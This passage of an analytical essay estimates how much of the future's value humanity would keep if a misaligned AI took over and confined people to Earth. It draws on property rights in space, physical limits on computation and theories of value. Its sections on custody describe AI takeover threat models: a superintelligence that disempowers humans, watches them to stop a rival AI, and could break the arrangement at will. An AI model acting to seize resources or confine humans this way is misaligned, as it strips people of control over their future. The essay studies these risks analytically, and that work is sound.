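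This disagreement affects how much an AI would leave to humans as well as whether they survive. If an AI compares each use of resources separately, any humans who survive probably get whatever arrangement satisfies it with the fewest resources. An AI that sets aside a fixed fraction for humans could give them much more. If that fraction were a billionth of its resources, it could accept a year's delay, equivalent to losing about three or four galaxies, and still have some 16 galaxies of the humans' share left.

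Whether the AI would spend the rest of its budget on humans depends on what it cares about. If it wants humanity to survive, keeping Earth safe might be enough. If it cares about what people want, and they want room to grow, it could spend its whole budget on them. Greenblatt considers respect for existing people's wishes a plausible motive, but he estimates only how likely those people are to survive. Nobody has offered comparable estimates of how much more they would get.

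### Property rights and shares of galaxies

Some writers imagine much larger holdings, with existing property rights extending into space. *If stars were given out today* divides the stars among living people in proportion to their present wealth. If only the Milky Way is available, people with less than $10,000 get an average of 0.16 stars each and millionaires get about 400. If the whole affectable universe is available, the poorest group get about 3 percent of a Milky Way each, and most of the middle class get several Milky Ways each. Dividing that universe equally would give each person about two and a half galaxies.

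The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It also discusses how to enforce property rights between star systems. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a future in which a few rich people own everything, though he thinks it unlikely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst anyone could end up with is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

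Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that human claims to own galaxies wouldn't survive superintelligence, because property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as someone with power enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away. If there were many AIs, they might respect each other's property as countries respect treaties, but Lermen sees no reason why they would include humans. *Dos Capital* makes a related criticism of an essay that assumed people would own galaxies but also called for heavy taxes on wealth, which override property rights.

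Guive Assadi argues that property might last if AIs could own things under the same rules as people, because robbing humans would threaten the rules that protected the AIs' own wealth. Daniel Filan, interviewing him for AXRP's *48* (2026), summarises his view as the claim that property rights are a stable way to coordinate. As historical evidence, Assadi notes in *The case for AI property rights* that the Soviet Union brought back limited private property after its early attempt at full communism, and that the Nordic social democratic parties dropped the idea of abolishing property before they won power.

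The people in that history needed each other's work, so it is less reassuring about AIs that need nothing from humans and could make a separate agreement among themselves. Assadi's argument is strongest for a period when AIs and humans still depend on each other. The rules would protect humans permanently only if the AIs never found it safe to change them.

These proposals mostly describe what humans might hold if they avoided custody. In his reply to Lermen, Alexander writes that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything." He defends galactic property only for a future in which AIs follow the instructions their makers intended and the present economy continues. Another commenter put the overall chance that an AI company's board will divide space among its shareholders at about 1 or 2 percent, but thought it would be higher if the company had aligned its AI and the board had taken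 charge of it. Another reader of Lermen's post suggested that galaxy-scale resources for individual humans would be a reasonable sign that AIs hadn't permanently disempowered humanity.

### What makes custody permanent

For custody to last, the AI has to stop humans from breaking out, and humans have to be able to trust the AI to keep its side of the arrangement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) illustrates what preventing a breakout could involve, although its proposal is for a future that humans govern. Every ship leaving the solar system would carry a guardian AI, which would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony, watch the colony's industry, prevent it from building a rival superintelligence and control which ships could leave. Each colony needs its own guardian because news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive.

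A misaligned AI could use the same system to confine humans. It would need one guardian for a single planet but billions for 20 galaxies, and a single failure might let humans build a rival. Forethought points out that identical guardians could all share a flaw, while having many designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. An AI worried about such failures has a reason to keep the reservation small, or to let humans exist only as software without access to the physical world, as Nesov suggests.

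Humans would have a 99 percent chance of keeping Earth for a billion years only if the chance of losing it in each year stayed below about one in a hundred billion. The AI's goodwill would have to last just as long, because the AI could stop steering its collectors around Earth at any time and the people there would have no way to prevent it.

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warns that whoever first takes the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary advantage into permanent material superiority. Humans would therefore have most of their bargaining power before an AI reached that point. Nesov likewise thinks that any chance of securing more than a sliver would come before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs, which would make poor custodians, might also be the most willing to accept a deal instead of taking over.

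If humans could renegotiate later, they could get more than Earth. A million-year delay would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of range. But the AI would have settled the rest in the meantime, so humans would need to offer something it wanted in exchange. Any territory they got would contain only the matter and energy the AI hadn't yet used.

Being free to leave Earth would gain humans a large share of space only if the AI had kept territory free for them or gave some up. Humans who set off after the AI would find the galaxies ahead of them occupied, and because the AI would already be at the limits of technology, they couldn't count on having better ships or weapons than the AI's.

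Forethought suggests that its guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. By then, people who had been confined to the solar system could no longer reach anything beyond the Local Group, which has only a few billionths of the reachable starlight.

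## How many minds could Earth alone support?

People who kept only Earth would have roughly 10^-30 of the reachable starlight, but they could do far more with it than people do now. If minds can run on computers, Earth could hold thousands, perhaps trillions, of times its present population. This mostly wouldn't raise the share of the future's value that humanity keeps, because the same computers would work just as well around every other star.

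### Biological lives

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the size of an Earth-bound future by multiplying how long humanity lasts by the number of lives in each century. For the duration he starts from natural risks. Humans have already survived long enough that the yearly chance of a natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years. He settles on a million years, a figure he takes from Ord. For population he uses the United Nations' projection of about 11 billion people in 2100:

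11 × 10^9 lives per century × 10^4 centuries ≈ 10^14 lives

That is about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. Newberry considers it a cautious estimate. Almost all published estimates of how many people Earth can support are above 4 billion, and some reach hundreds of billions or trillions.

Under custody, a million years is probably too short. An AI that meant the arrangement to last would presumably deflect asteroids and stop humans from destroying themselves. Earth's habitability would then set the limit, at about another billion years. A steady population of one billion would produce 10^16 lives in that time, and 11 billion would produce 10^17. (Newberry's table also has a figure of 10^16 for Earth, but he gets it from ten billion lives per century over 100 million years.)

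Newberry expects about 10^30 lives over the whole future, including space. This is an average over scenarios, weighted by probability, and it is low by his own numbers. He estimates that a Milky Way full of biological people would hold about 10^35 lives, so a one-in-100,000 chance of that would already add 10^30 to the average. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimates how many lives are possible rather than how many to expect. He gives at least 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 lives if digital minds count.

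Dividing 10^16 lives on Earth by Bostrom's 10^35 gives Earth a share of 10^-19, about a hundred billion times its share of the starlight. The two shares differ so much because Bostrom's biological estimate counts only lives on planets. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, with a billion people on each for a billion years. That amounts to 10^19 lightly populated Earths, and nearly all the starlight misses them. People who built habitats in open space could use much more of that light, which would reduce Earth's share.

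### Digital minds on present computers

The number of digital minds a planet can run depends on how much computing each one needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 percent.

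Carlsmith says these numbers should be "held lightly". They concern only what a brain can do, so using them to count minds requires also assuming that a computer matching a brain's abilities would have experiences that matter.

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Present AI chips perform on the order of 10^12 operations per joule, so a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would use about 1,000 watts. If computers could use all the absorbed sunlight, Earth would support

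1.2 × 10^17 W / 10^3 W per mind ≈ 10^14 minds

at once, or about 15,000 for every person now alive. If each life lasted a century, that would make 10^21 lives over a billion years. Across Carlsmith's plausible range the number of minds runs from 10^12 to 10^16. If a mind needed 10^21 operations per second, Earth could run only about a hundred million, far fewer than its present human population.

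The calculation leaves out losses in turning sunlight into electricity and the power that memory and cooling need. Matter isn't a serious constraint, because at ten kilograms per mind the hardware would weigh 10^15 kilograms, less than a billionth of Earth's mass.

Newberry also estimates about 10^14 minds, or 140 trillion, by assuming that computers could support a conscious mind on as little power as a human brain uses. This total comes from his footnote, where he divides 1 percent of 170,000 terawatts of sunlight by 12 watts per mind. The numbers in his main text (20 watts for a brain and 1,730 terawatts of sunlight) give a different total. He assumes computers about 80 times as efficient as present chips but gives them only a hundredth of the sunlight, so his estimate agrees with the calculation above only by coincidence.

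### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit. Before the erasure, the bit might be a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it is a 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states have become one. But the basic laws of physics don't let two states of a closed system merge. The difference must survive somewhere, and it ends up as extra disorder, or entropy, outside the bit. Erasing one bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Putting that much entropy into surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat

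E = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At 290 kelvin, or 17 degrees Celsius, it is 2.8 × 10^-21 joules.

The number of minds this allows depends on how many bits each operation erases. If each erased one bit, which is optimistic for ordinary arithmetic, a mind that needed 10^15 operations per second could run on about three millionths of a watt. The sunlight Earth absorbs could then power 4 × 10^22 minds, about 360 million times as many as present chips allow. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the number would be 4 × 10^19.

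Even the higher figure isn't a strict ceiling, because a computer can avoid most erasures by computing reversibly. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes the method. The computer keeps every intermediate result, writes out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until it returns to its starting state. In principle, it needs to spend energy only on setting the inputs and writing the output. In practice, it must also erase some bits to correct errors and clear memory for new uses.

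Bennett, Hanson and Riedel point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that running a computer forwards at any definite speed also loses energy, through something like friction. Slower steps lose less. A digital mind running slowly wouldn't feel slow to itself, although the outside world would seem to speed up. Earth might therefore get more experience from each joule by running its minds slowly, at least until correcting the errors that build up over time takes more energy than the slowness saves.

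### Keeping the biosphere alive

Computers turn almost all the energy they use into heat. If they ran on all the sunlight Earth now absorbs, the planet would give off about as much heat as before, but its plants would have no light. People who wanted forests and oceans as well as digital minds could cover a small part of the surface with solar panels. They could also use another energy source, such as nuclear fusion, but this would add to the heat from the Sun.

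A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Sandberg and colleagues use this balance to find the temperature of a civilisation of radius r that uses power P. Leaving out the tiny contribution from the far-future sky, it is

T = (P / 4πσr²)^(1/4)

where σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. Earth's radius and 1.2 × 10^17 watts give about 255 kelvin. (The ground is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.) Because of the fourth root, 1 percent more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1 percent, or 0.6 degrees. Ten percent more raises it by about 6 degrees. Melting ice and extra water vapour would probably add to the warming.

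If the biosphere can tolerate computers on Earth using as much power as 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, they could use 1.2 × 10^15 watts. That is enough for about 10^12 minds on present chips or 4 × 10^20 at the Landauer limit. Preserving the biosphere would lower the number of minds to a hundredth of what power equal to all the absorbed sunlight could support. Putting the computers in orbit would avoid the problem, but only if the AI left humans some space there.

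An AI guarding against a rival superintelligence might allow much less computing on Earth than the biosphere could tolerate, because a trillion digital minds would be harder to monitor than ten billion people.

### More welfare from the same energy

All these figures assume minds roughly like ours. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without these limits.

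If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create minds whose wants are trivial to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. On some theories, satisfying such a preference would not add to well-being. But Shulman and Bostrom think that love, knowledge and achievement would also take few resources to provide in virtual worlds.

The best size for a mind is also unlikely to be human size. The most efficient choice is a vast number of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, or a few giant ones if it grows faster. Much of the human brain does little for welfare. For example, a large part of the cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people can be just as aware as anyone else.

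Speed, another advantage on Shulman and Bostrom's list, would help Earth less. Digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than people, but at low speeds, doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware, so a fixed supply of sunlight would produce about the same amount of experience at either speed. Once friction matters, faster minds would produce less experience from the same sunlight.

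The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh human interests. One mind might gain more from resources than any human could, or a great many ordinary minds might matter more in total. The distinction matters to anyone who doubts that many small benefits add up to a large one, but it doesn't affect an estimate of how much welfare Earth could support, since both kinds of mind would raise the total.

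Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. On a view that adds up welfare, this split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find the split at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

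The same split would be much less attractive on Earth alone. One ten-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 12 trillion watts, which is no more than humanity already uses, and people would also need farmland. Humans and digital minds would compete for Earth's energy, which they wouldn't do if they had billions of galaxies to share.

### Why better computers don't change the ratio

Suppose technology supports m minds per watt. Earth's share of all the minds that could run on reachable starlight is then

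(m × 1.2 × 10^17) / (m × 4 × 10^46) = 3 × 10^-30

The m cancels. It also cancels if it stands for welfare per watt, so super-beneficiaries make no difference to the ratio either.

| Efficiency | Power per mind | Minds on Earth | Minds on all reachable starlight | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips | 1,000 W | 10^14 | 4 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^-30 |
| A human brain | 20 W | 6 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^-30 |
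| Landauer limit, one bit per operation | 3 × 10^-6 W | 4 × 10^22 | 10^52 | 3 × 10^-30 |

These are the numbers of minds running at one time, with computers using all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Limiting computers to 1 percent of that sunlight to protect the biosphere would reduce Earth's share to 3 × 10^-32.

Newberry makes the same assumption when he treats digital minds as a "constant multiplier" on the number of lives in each scenario, but his table seems to contradict it. He lists 10^14 digital lives per century on Earth and 10^44 in the reachable universe, so Earth's share is 10^-30. For biological people, he lists 10^10 and 10^35, so Earth's share is 10^-25, which is 100,000 times larger.

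The difference comes from an arithmetic error. He estimates that the solar system could support 2 × 10^19 biological lives per century and says he multiplies this by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 10^11. That gives 2 × 10^30, but he writes 10^25. With the correction, the reachable universe could support about 10^40 biological lives per century, and Earth's share is again about 10^-30. Newberry calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors, and this error doesn't affect his conclusion that the future could be vast.

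### When the ratio does change

The efficiency of minds cancels out of the comparison between Earth and the cosmos only if both have the same kind of minds. Comparing digital minds in one with biological people in the other can give a very different answer. The table assumes a billion years on Earth and uses Bostrom's totals for the cosmos. For digital minds on Earth, it assumes computing at the Landauer limit, powered by all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

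| Lives on Earth | Lives in the cosmos | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|
| biological, 10^16 | biological, 10^35 | 10^-19 |
| digital, 4 × 10^29 | digital, 10^58 | 4 × 10^-29 |
| digital, 4 × 10^29 | biological, 10^35 | 4 × 10^-6 |
| biological, 10^16 | digital, 10^58 | 10^-42 |

A digital Earth compares even better with Newberry's expected 10^30 lives, since it would support about 40 percent as many. But comparing a digital Earth with a biological cosmos makes sense only if people confined to Earth would switch to digital minds and people free to settle the galaxies wouldn't. The share kept is measured against a future that goes exceptionally well, which would presumably include digital lives too if they are good.

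The opposite mismatch, in which Earth stays biological but the best possible future was digital, is easier to imagine. People on Earth might prefer to stay in their bodies, or the AI might not allow them large computers. This mismatch makes the share in the last row a trillion times smaller than Earth's share of the starlight.

The top row is much higher than the physical ratio because Bostrom's biological people use very little of the available energy. His digital total is 10^23 times his biological one, and Newberry warns against applying that multiplier at every scale. On Earth, the multiplier would turn 10^16 lives into 10^39, about two billion times as many as the Landauer calculation allows.

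Computing efficiency also no longer cancels out of the comparison between Earth and the cosmos if value levels off as the number of minds grows. Better computers could then bring Earth close to the upper limit of value, while adding almost nothing to a cosmos already near that limit.

Temperature can also change the ratio. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and computers on a living planet have to shed their heat at close to 290 kelvin. The background radiation in space is at about 3 kelvin, so a civilisation elsewhere might erase up to a hundred times as many bits with each joule. To get the full benefit, it would need enormous radiators, because cold surfaces give off heat slowly. A shell that radiated all the Sun's energy at 30 kelvin would be about 175 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. At that temperature, erasing a bit would take about a tenth of the energy it takes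 on Earth, so Earth's share would be about ten times smaller.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The gains from cold could be much larger in the distant future. As space expands, the background radiation cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. By the Landauer limit, a joule used then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that we may see no signs of alien civilisations because advanced aliens have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

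They conclude that turning Earth's mass into energy in the far future would power more computation than using up the observable universe today, if waiting multiplies the computation each kilogram can support by 10^30. The observable universe contains only about 10^28 times Earth's mass. They suggest that a civilisation with limited wants might be content to stay at home and wait.

This claim compares Earth in the far future with the universe now, so it may not mean that an Earth-bound humanity would keep more of the future's value. A civilisation that held billions of galaxies could wait too, and the factor of 10^30 would then cancel like any other gain in efficiency.

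The full gain is also unachievable in practice. At 10^-30 kelvin, even a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic. Below that temperature, most errors would come from quantum effects that further cooling doesn't prevent. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and a joule would then erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can at today's background temperature.

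Bennett and colleagues argue that there is no reason to wait yet. Erasing a bit requires somewhere to put the entropy, and the original argument assumes that it has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects that could absorb it instead. Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and move the entropy into the cold object until both reach the same temperature. With entropy measured in units of k, the number of bits this can erase is

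(S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The background temperature doesn't appear in the formula, so the number is the same now as in a trillion years.

Waiting helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to one temperature. The only remaining source of power is then the difference between that matter and the sky. If T is the temperature of the sky and the matter starts at a much higher temperature T_R with heat capacity C, the civilisation can erase about

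C × T_R / (k × T × ln 2)

bits. Halving T doubles the number. A civilisation that used up each small drop in temperature as it came would gain almost nothing from the cooling, so it should wait until the sky is as cold as it will get.

The reply is convincing about the present, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised his argument fairly. Its claims about the far future are less certain, because Bennett and colleagues treat the background radiation as an unlimited store of cold. They warn that a more realistic model could undermine both sides' conclusions.

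If there is a gain from waiting, a living Earth would probably miss it. To keep its temperature steady, the planet has to continuously radiate about 1.2 × 10^17 watts into space at close to today's temperature. Bennett and colleagues say a patient civilisation should avoid this kind of loss. If the best feasible future got the full benefit of computing at 10^-8 kelvin, each joule would support about 30 billion times as much computation as on Earth's surface. Earth's share would then fall from 3 × 10^-30 to about 10^-40.

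Digital people could try to do better by shutting down and saving Earth's matter for later. The planet's mass is equivalent to roughly 100 million times the energy it will absorb from the Sun in a billion years, although nobody knows how to release it all. The digital people would have to trust the AI to guard a dormant planet for hundreds of billions of years, and it would have a growing reason not to. Bennett and colleagues point out that even inert matter is useful in a cooling universe, because a civilisation can build containers from it, trap some background radiation inside, and use that radiation as another place to put entropy.

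## What is kept if value grows in step with resources?

Earth's share of the future's value equals its share of the reachable starlight only if value grows in proportion to resources. On a linear view it does, at least for large amounts. The best-known is total utilitarianism, which measures how good a world is by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it. If one star supports a society with a certain amount of wellbeing, a second star with an identical society adds the same amount, and so does the ten-billionth.

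Moorhouse and MacAskill call this independence between parcels of resources "separability", and some other views have it too. Critical-level views, for example, count only the wellbeing in each life above some positive threshold, but still add up value one life at a time. Even a view that measures value by average wellbeing becomes linear in resources if some being could turn any amount of resources into a proportional amount of wellbeing, because giving that being everything would raise the average most.

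A linear view can accept that a tenth meal adds less to a person's wellbeing than the first, while still counting each unit of wellbeing equally. Large civilisations might get more out of each star through specialisation and trade, though Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these gains level off at the largest scales.

### Multiplying two ratios

Value-efficiency is the moral value a civilisation produces per unit of resources. If the reservation contains resources r and humans use them with value-efficiency e, it produces value r × e. The best feasible future uses resources R with an average value-efficiency E, so it produces R × E. Leaving aside any value the AI itself creates,

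share kept = (r / R) × (e / E)

If humans use their reservation as well as the best feasible future would use the same resources, the second ratio is 1 and only the physical share matters. Humanity then keeps 4.5 × 10^-30 of the value if it has only Earth's sunlight, and 10^-20 if it has the whole Sun. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth (5 × 10^-11) of the value of a best feasible future, provided nobody uses the other galaxies for extremely good ends.

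The table shows what happens when humans use their resources less well. The rows for Earth and the Sun measure resources by light, and the row for the Milky Way counts galaxies.

| What humans keep | As value-efficient as the best future | A thousandth as efficient | A millionth as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 4.5 × 10^-30 | 4.5 × 10^-33 | 4.5 × 10^-36 |
| The whole Sun | 10^-20 | 10^-23 | 10^-26 |
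| The Milky Way | 5 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^-17 |
| Half of everything | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-7 |

Even a modest shortfall in the number of minds on Earth would greatly reduce the share kept. Suppose ten billion people live on a green Earth, while the best feasible future runs digital minds on chips like today's. The sunlight Earth absorbs could power about 10^14 such minds. If each has as much wellbeing as a person, Earth holds only about a ten-thousandth of the wellbeing it could, and the share kept falls from 3 × 10^-30 to about 3 × 10^-34.

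### Why ordinary good lives may be a poor use of a star

So far the minds differ only in how much energy they need. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that possible uses of resources also differ enormously in how good they are. They think the distribution of value-efficiency (value per unit of resources) is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries follow this pattern.

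Moorhouse and MacAskill take some of their evidence from people's best experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two within one person's life is weak evidence for a factor of a million between kinds of mind, and none of these comparisons measures value per unit of energy.

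Their more general argument doesn't depend on such reports. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future would repeat it as many times as possible. It might be a planet that flourishes for an entire epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If only pleasure and pain matter, as some utilitarians believe, the most efficient arrangement is what Carl Shulman calls "hedonium". There are so many possible arrangements that one chosen for reasons other than its value is unlikely to come close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the vast majority have essentially no value.

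We would also expect fat tails if value depends on multiplying several qualities together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In a simple model, each quality gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of a future is the product of its scores. The reported results fit a model with five qualities. The average future scores about 0.03, one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A single low score can make the product low even when the other scores are high. For example, six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

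Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how far ordinary good lives fall below the best use of resources. They argue that uncertainty strengthens their case, because anyone who thinks the distribution might be fat-tailed should have an expected distribution that is fat-tailed. That's true, but the effect on the share kept depends on the choice of units. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the best use is twice as good as an ordinary happy life and a 10 percent chance that it is a million times as good. If we fix the value of the ordinary life at 1, the best use has an expected value of about 100,000, so the ordinary life is nearly worthless by comparison. If we fix the best use at 1 instead, the ordinary life has an expected value of 0.45. The argument supports a large loss, but we can't tell how large without a reason to prefer one of these units.

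People on Earth could avoid this loss by optimising the reservation, but they would have to know what to optimise for, and theories of wellbeing disagree. If only conscious experience matters, lives of striving and discovery might waste resources that could have supported machines in a state of bliss. If knowledge, friendship and achievement matter in themselves, it would be wasteful to use those resources on the machines. On the total view, the best outcome might be a vast number of beings who each have fairly low wellbeing, so even a small population with excellent lives could miss almost all the value.

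People who liked their lives on Earth would have little reason to make these changes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people don't find it intuitive that adding people makes a society better, even if the extra people would be glad to exist. Full optimisation might also leave no room for humans as they are now, and custody differs from extinction because it keeps those humans alive.

Optimising Earth couldn't make up for the lack of resources. A perfectly run Earth could be more value-efficient than the best feasible future, which may fall short of perfection. But in the five-quality model, perfection is only about twice as good as the 99.9th percentile, and Earth would need to be about 10^29 times as value-efficient as the best feasible future to keep even half the value.

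### A tiny share of an enormous total

On a linear view, keeping only Earth is almost as far from the best outcome as extinction is. If the scale from extinction to the best feasible future were 16.5 billion light years long, the radius of the reachable universe, an optimised Earth would be less than a millimetre from extinction.

Life on Earth would still have value. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that such fractions can have a "missing mood", because a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value can sound barren. The joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far. A steady population of 11 billion would produce 10^17 lives on Earth in a billion years, roughly a million times as many as there have been up to now.

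### A small chance of everything

The low score is still hard to accept for a future that seems wonderful. The people in Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia are free, peaceful and happy, and can choose among many cultures and ways of life. Science keeps advancing, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

In 2025 MacAskill considered a utopia that stays within the solar system and ends in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase. Since there are about 10^22 reachable stars, civilisation could be more than 10^22 times as large. On a linear view, a one-in-10^22 chance of an ideal society across all the stars, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than a guarantee of the utopia. That chance is smaller than the chance of winning a one-in-ten-million lottery three times in a row. MacAskill thinks this may be the most serious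 problem for classical utilitarianism.

The figure of 10^22 understates the case for the gamble, because it assumes that each star would support only one society the size of the utopia. The reachable starlight could power about 4 × 10^43 digital minds on present chips. If these minds were as happy as the people in the utopia, total utilitarianism would favour the gamble even at odds of one in 10^32.

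MacAskill also gives a less extreme case, a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90 percent chance of extinction. The expected size is two utopias, so on a linear view, it is better than one utopia for certain. He finds that wrong as well. This case is harder for defenders of linear views to dismiss, since 10 percent isn't a tiny probability and 20 isn't too large to imagine.

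One reply, which Moorhouse makes in the discussion thread, is that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one to choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that someone could hold a linear view about value and still accept a rule against such gambles, perhaps because it is wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf. Such a rule would stop a total utilitarian from gambling away the solar system, but she would still have to hope that the gamble happened without her involvement. The rule wouldn't raise the share kept, because that share measures how good custody is.

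### Every theory of risk has a cost

Another reply is that the alternatives are no better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

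Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good risky prospects are must have at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- A reckless theory will give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one.
- A timid theory will sometimes refuse to accept a tiny drop in the probability of a prize in return for any increase in its size.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

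The proof follows the same steps as the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, so a series of improvements can make the probability arbitrarily small. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, so it is reckless. Total utilitarianism, combined with the usual rule of maximising expected value, is reckless because it puts no upper limit on the value of creating good lives.

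A timid theory can imply that a long series of changes, each of which looks like a clear improvement, leaves a raffle no better than it was at the start. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed so that a win saves 10,000, except that 1 percent of wins go slightly wrong and save only 999. That seems much better. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one life fewer when a win goes wrong. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody.

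The most natural timid view puts an upper limit on value, but then the importance of helping people can depend on events far away. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value would already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. Wilkinson similarly argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that theories which avoid recklessness make our choices depend on events in ancient Egypt that we can't affect, and he thinks recklessness is much more plausible than that. He defends this argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

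Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because it would rule out the one-in-10^22 gamble but not the one with a 10 percent chance of success. It would also make the exact cutoff absurdly important. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a gamble whose chance of creating 10^80 lives is just below the cutoff would count as no better than one whose chance of creating a single life is just above it.

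Reckless theories have their own problems. If prizes can grow without limit, some gambles are better than every outcome they could produce, so whatever you won, you would rather trade it for another try. A reckless theory also tends to rank any chance of infinite value above any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost everything searching for it instead of building a utopia. If infinite value is a real possibility, the fraction of the stars that humans keep may hardly matter on such a theory, because even a tiny change in the chance of achieving infinite value would matter more.

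Beckstead and Thomas concede that the case against recklessness may rest partly on unreliable intuitions, because people find huge numbers hard to grasp and anyone who offered an extreme gamble in real life might be lying. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that the more he thinks about such gambles, the more strongly he opposes them. MacAskill's 10 percent case supports Barrett here, since its numbers are easy to grasp.

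Others question whether a theory has to rank every gamble. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that refusing all extreme gambles conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the rule that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. He suggests that people who dislike recklessness should instead allow incomplete preferences, so that neither the certain good nor the gamble has to rank higher. There might then be no exact probability at which custody and the gamble are equally good, and the share kept would be a range instead of a single number. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, goes further, arguing that people can reasonably stop using the theory when it leads to paradox.

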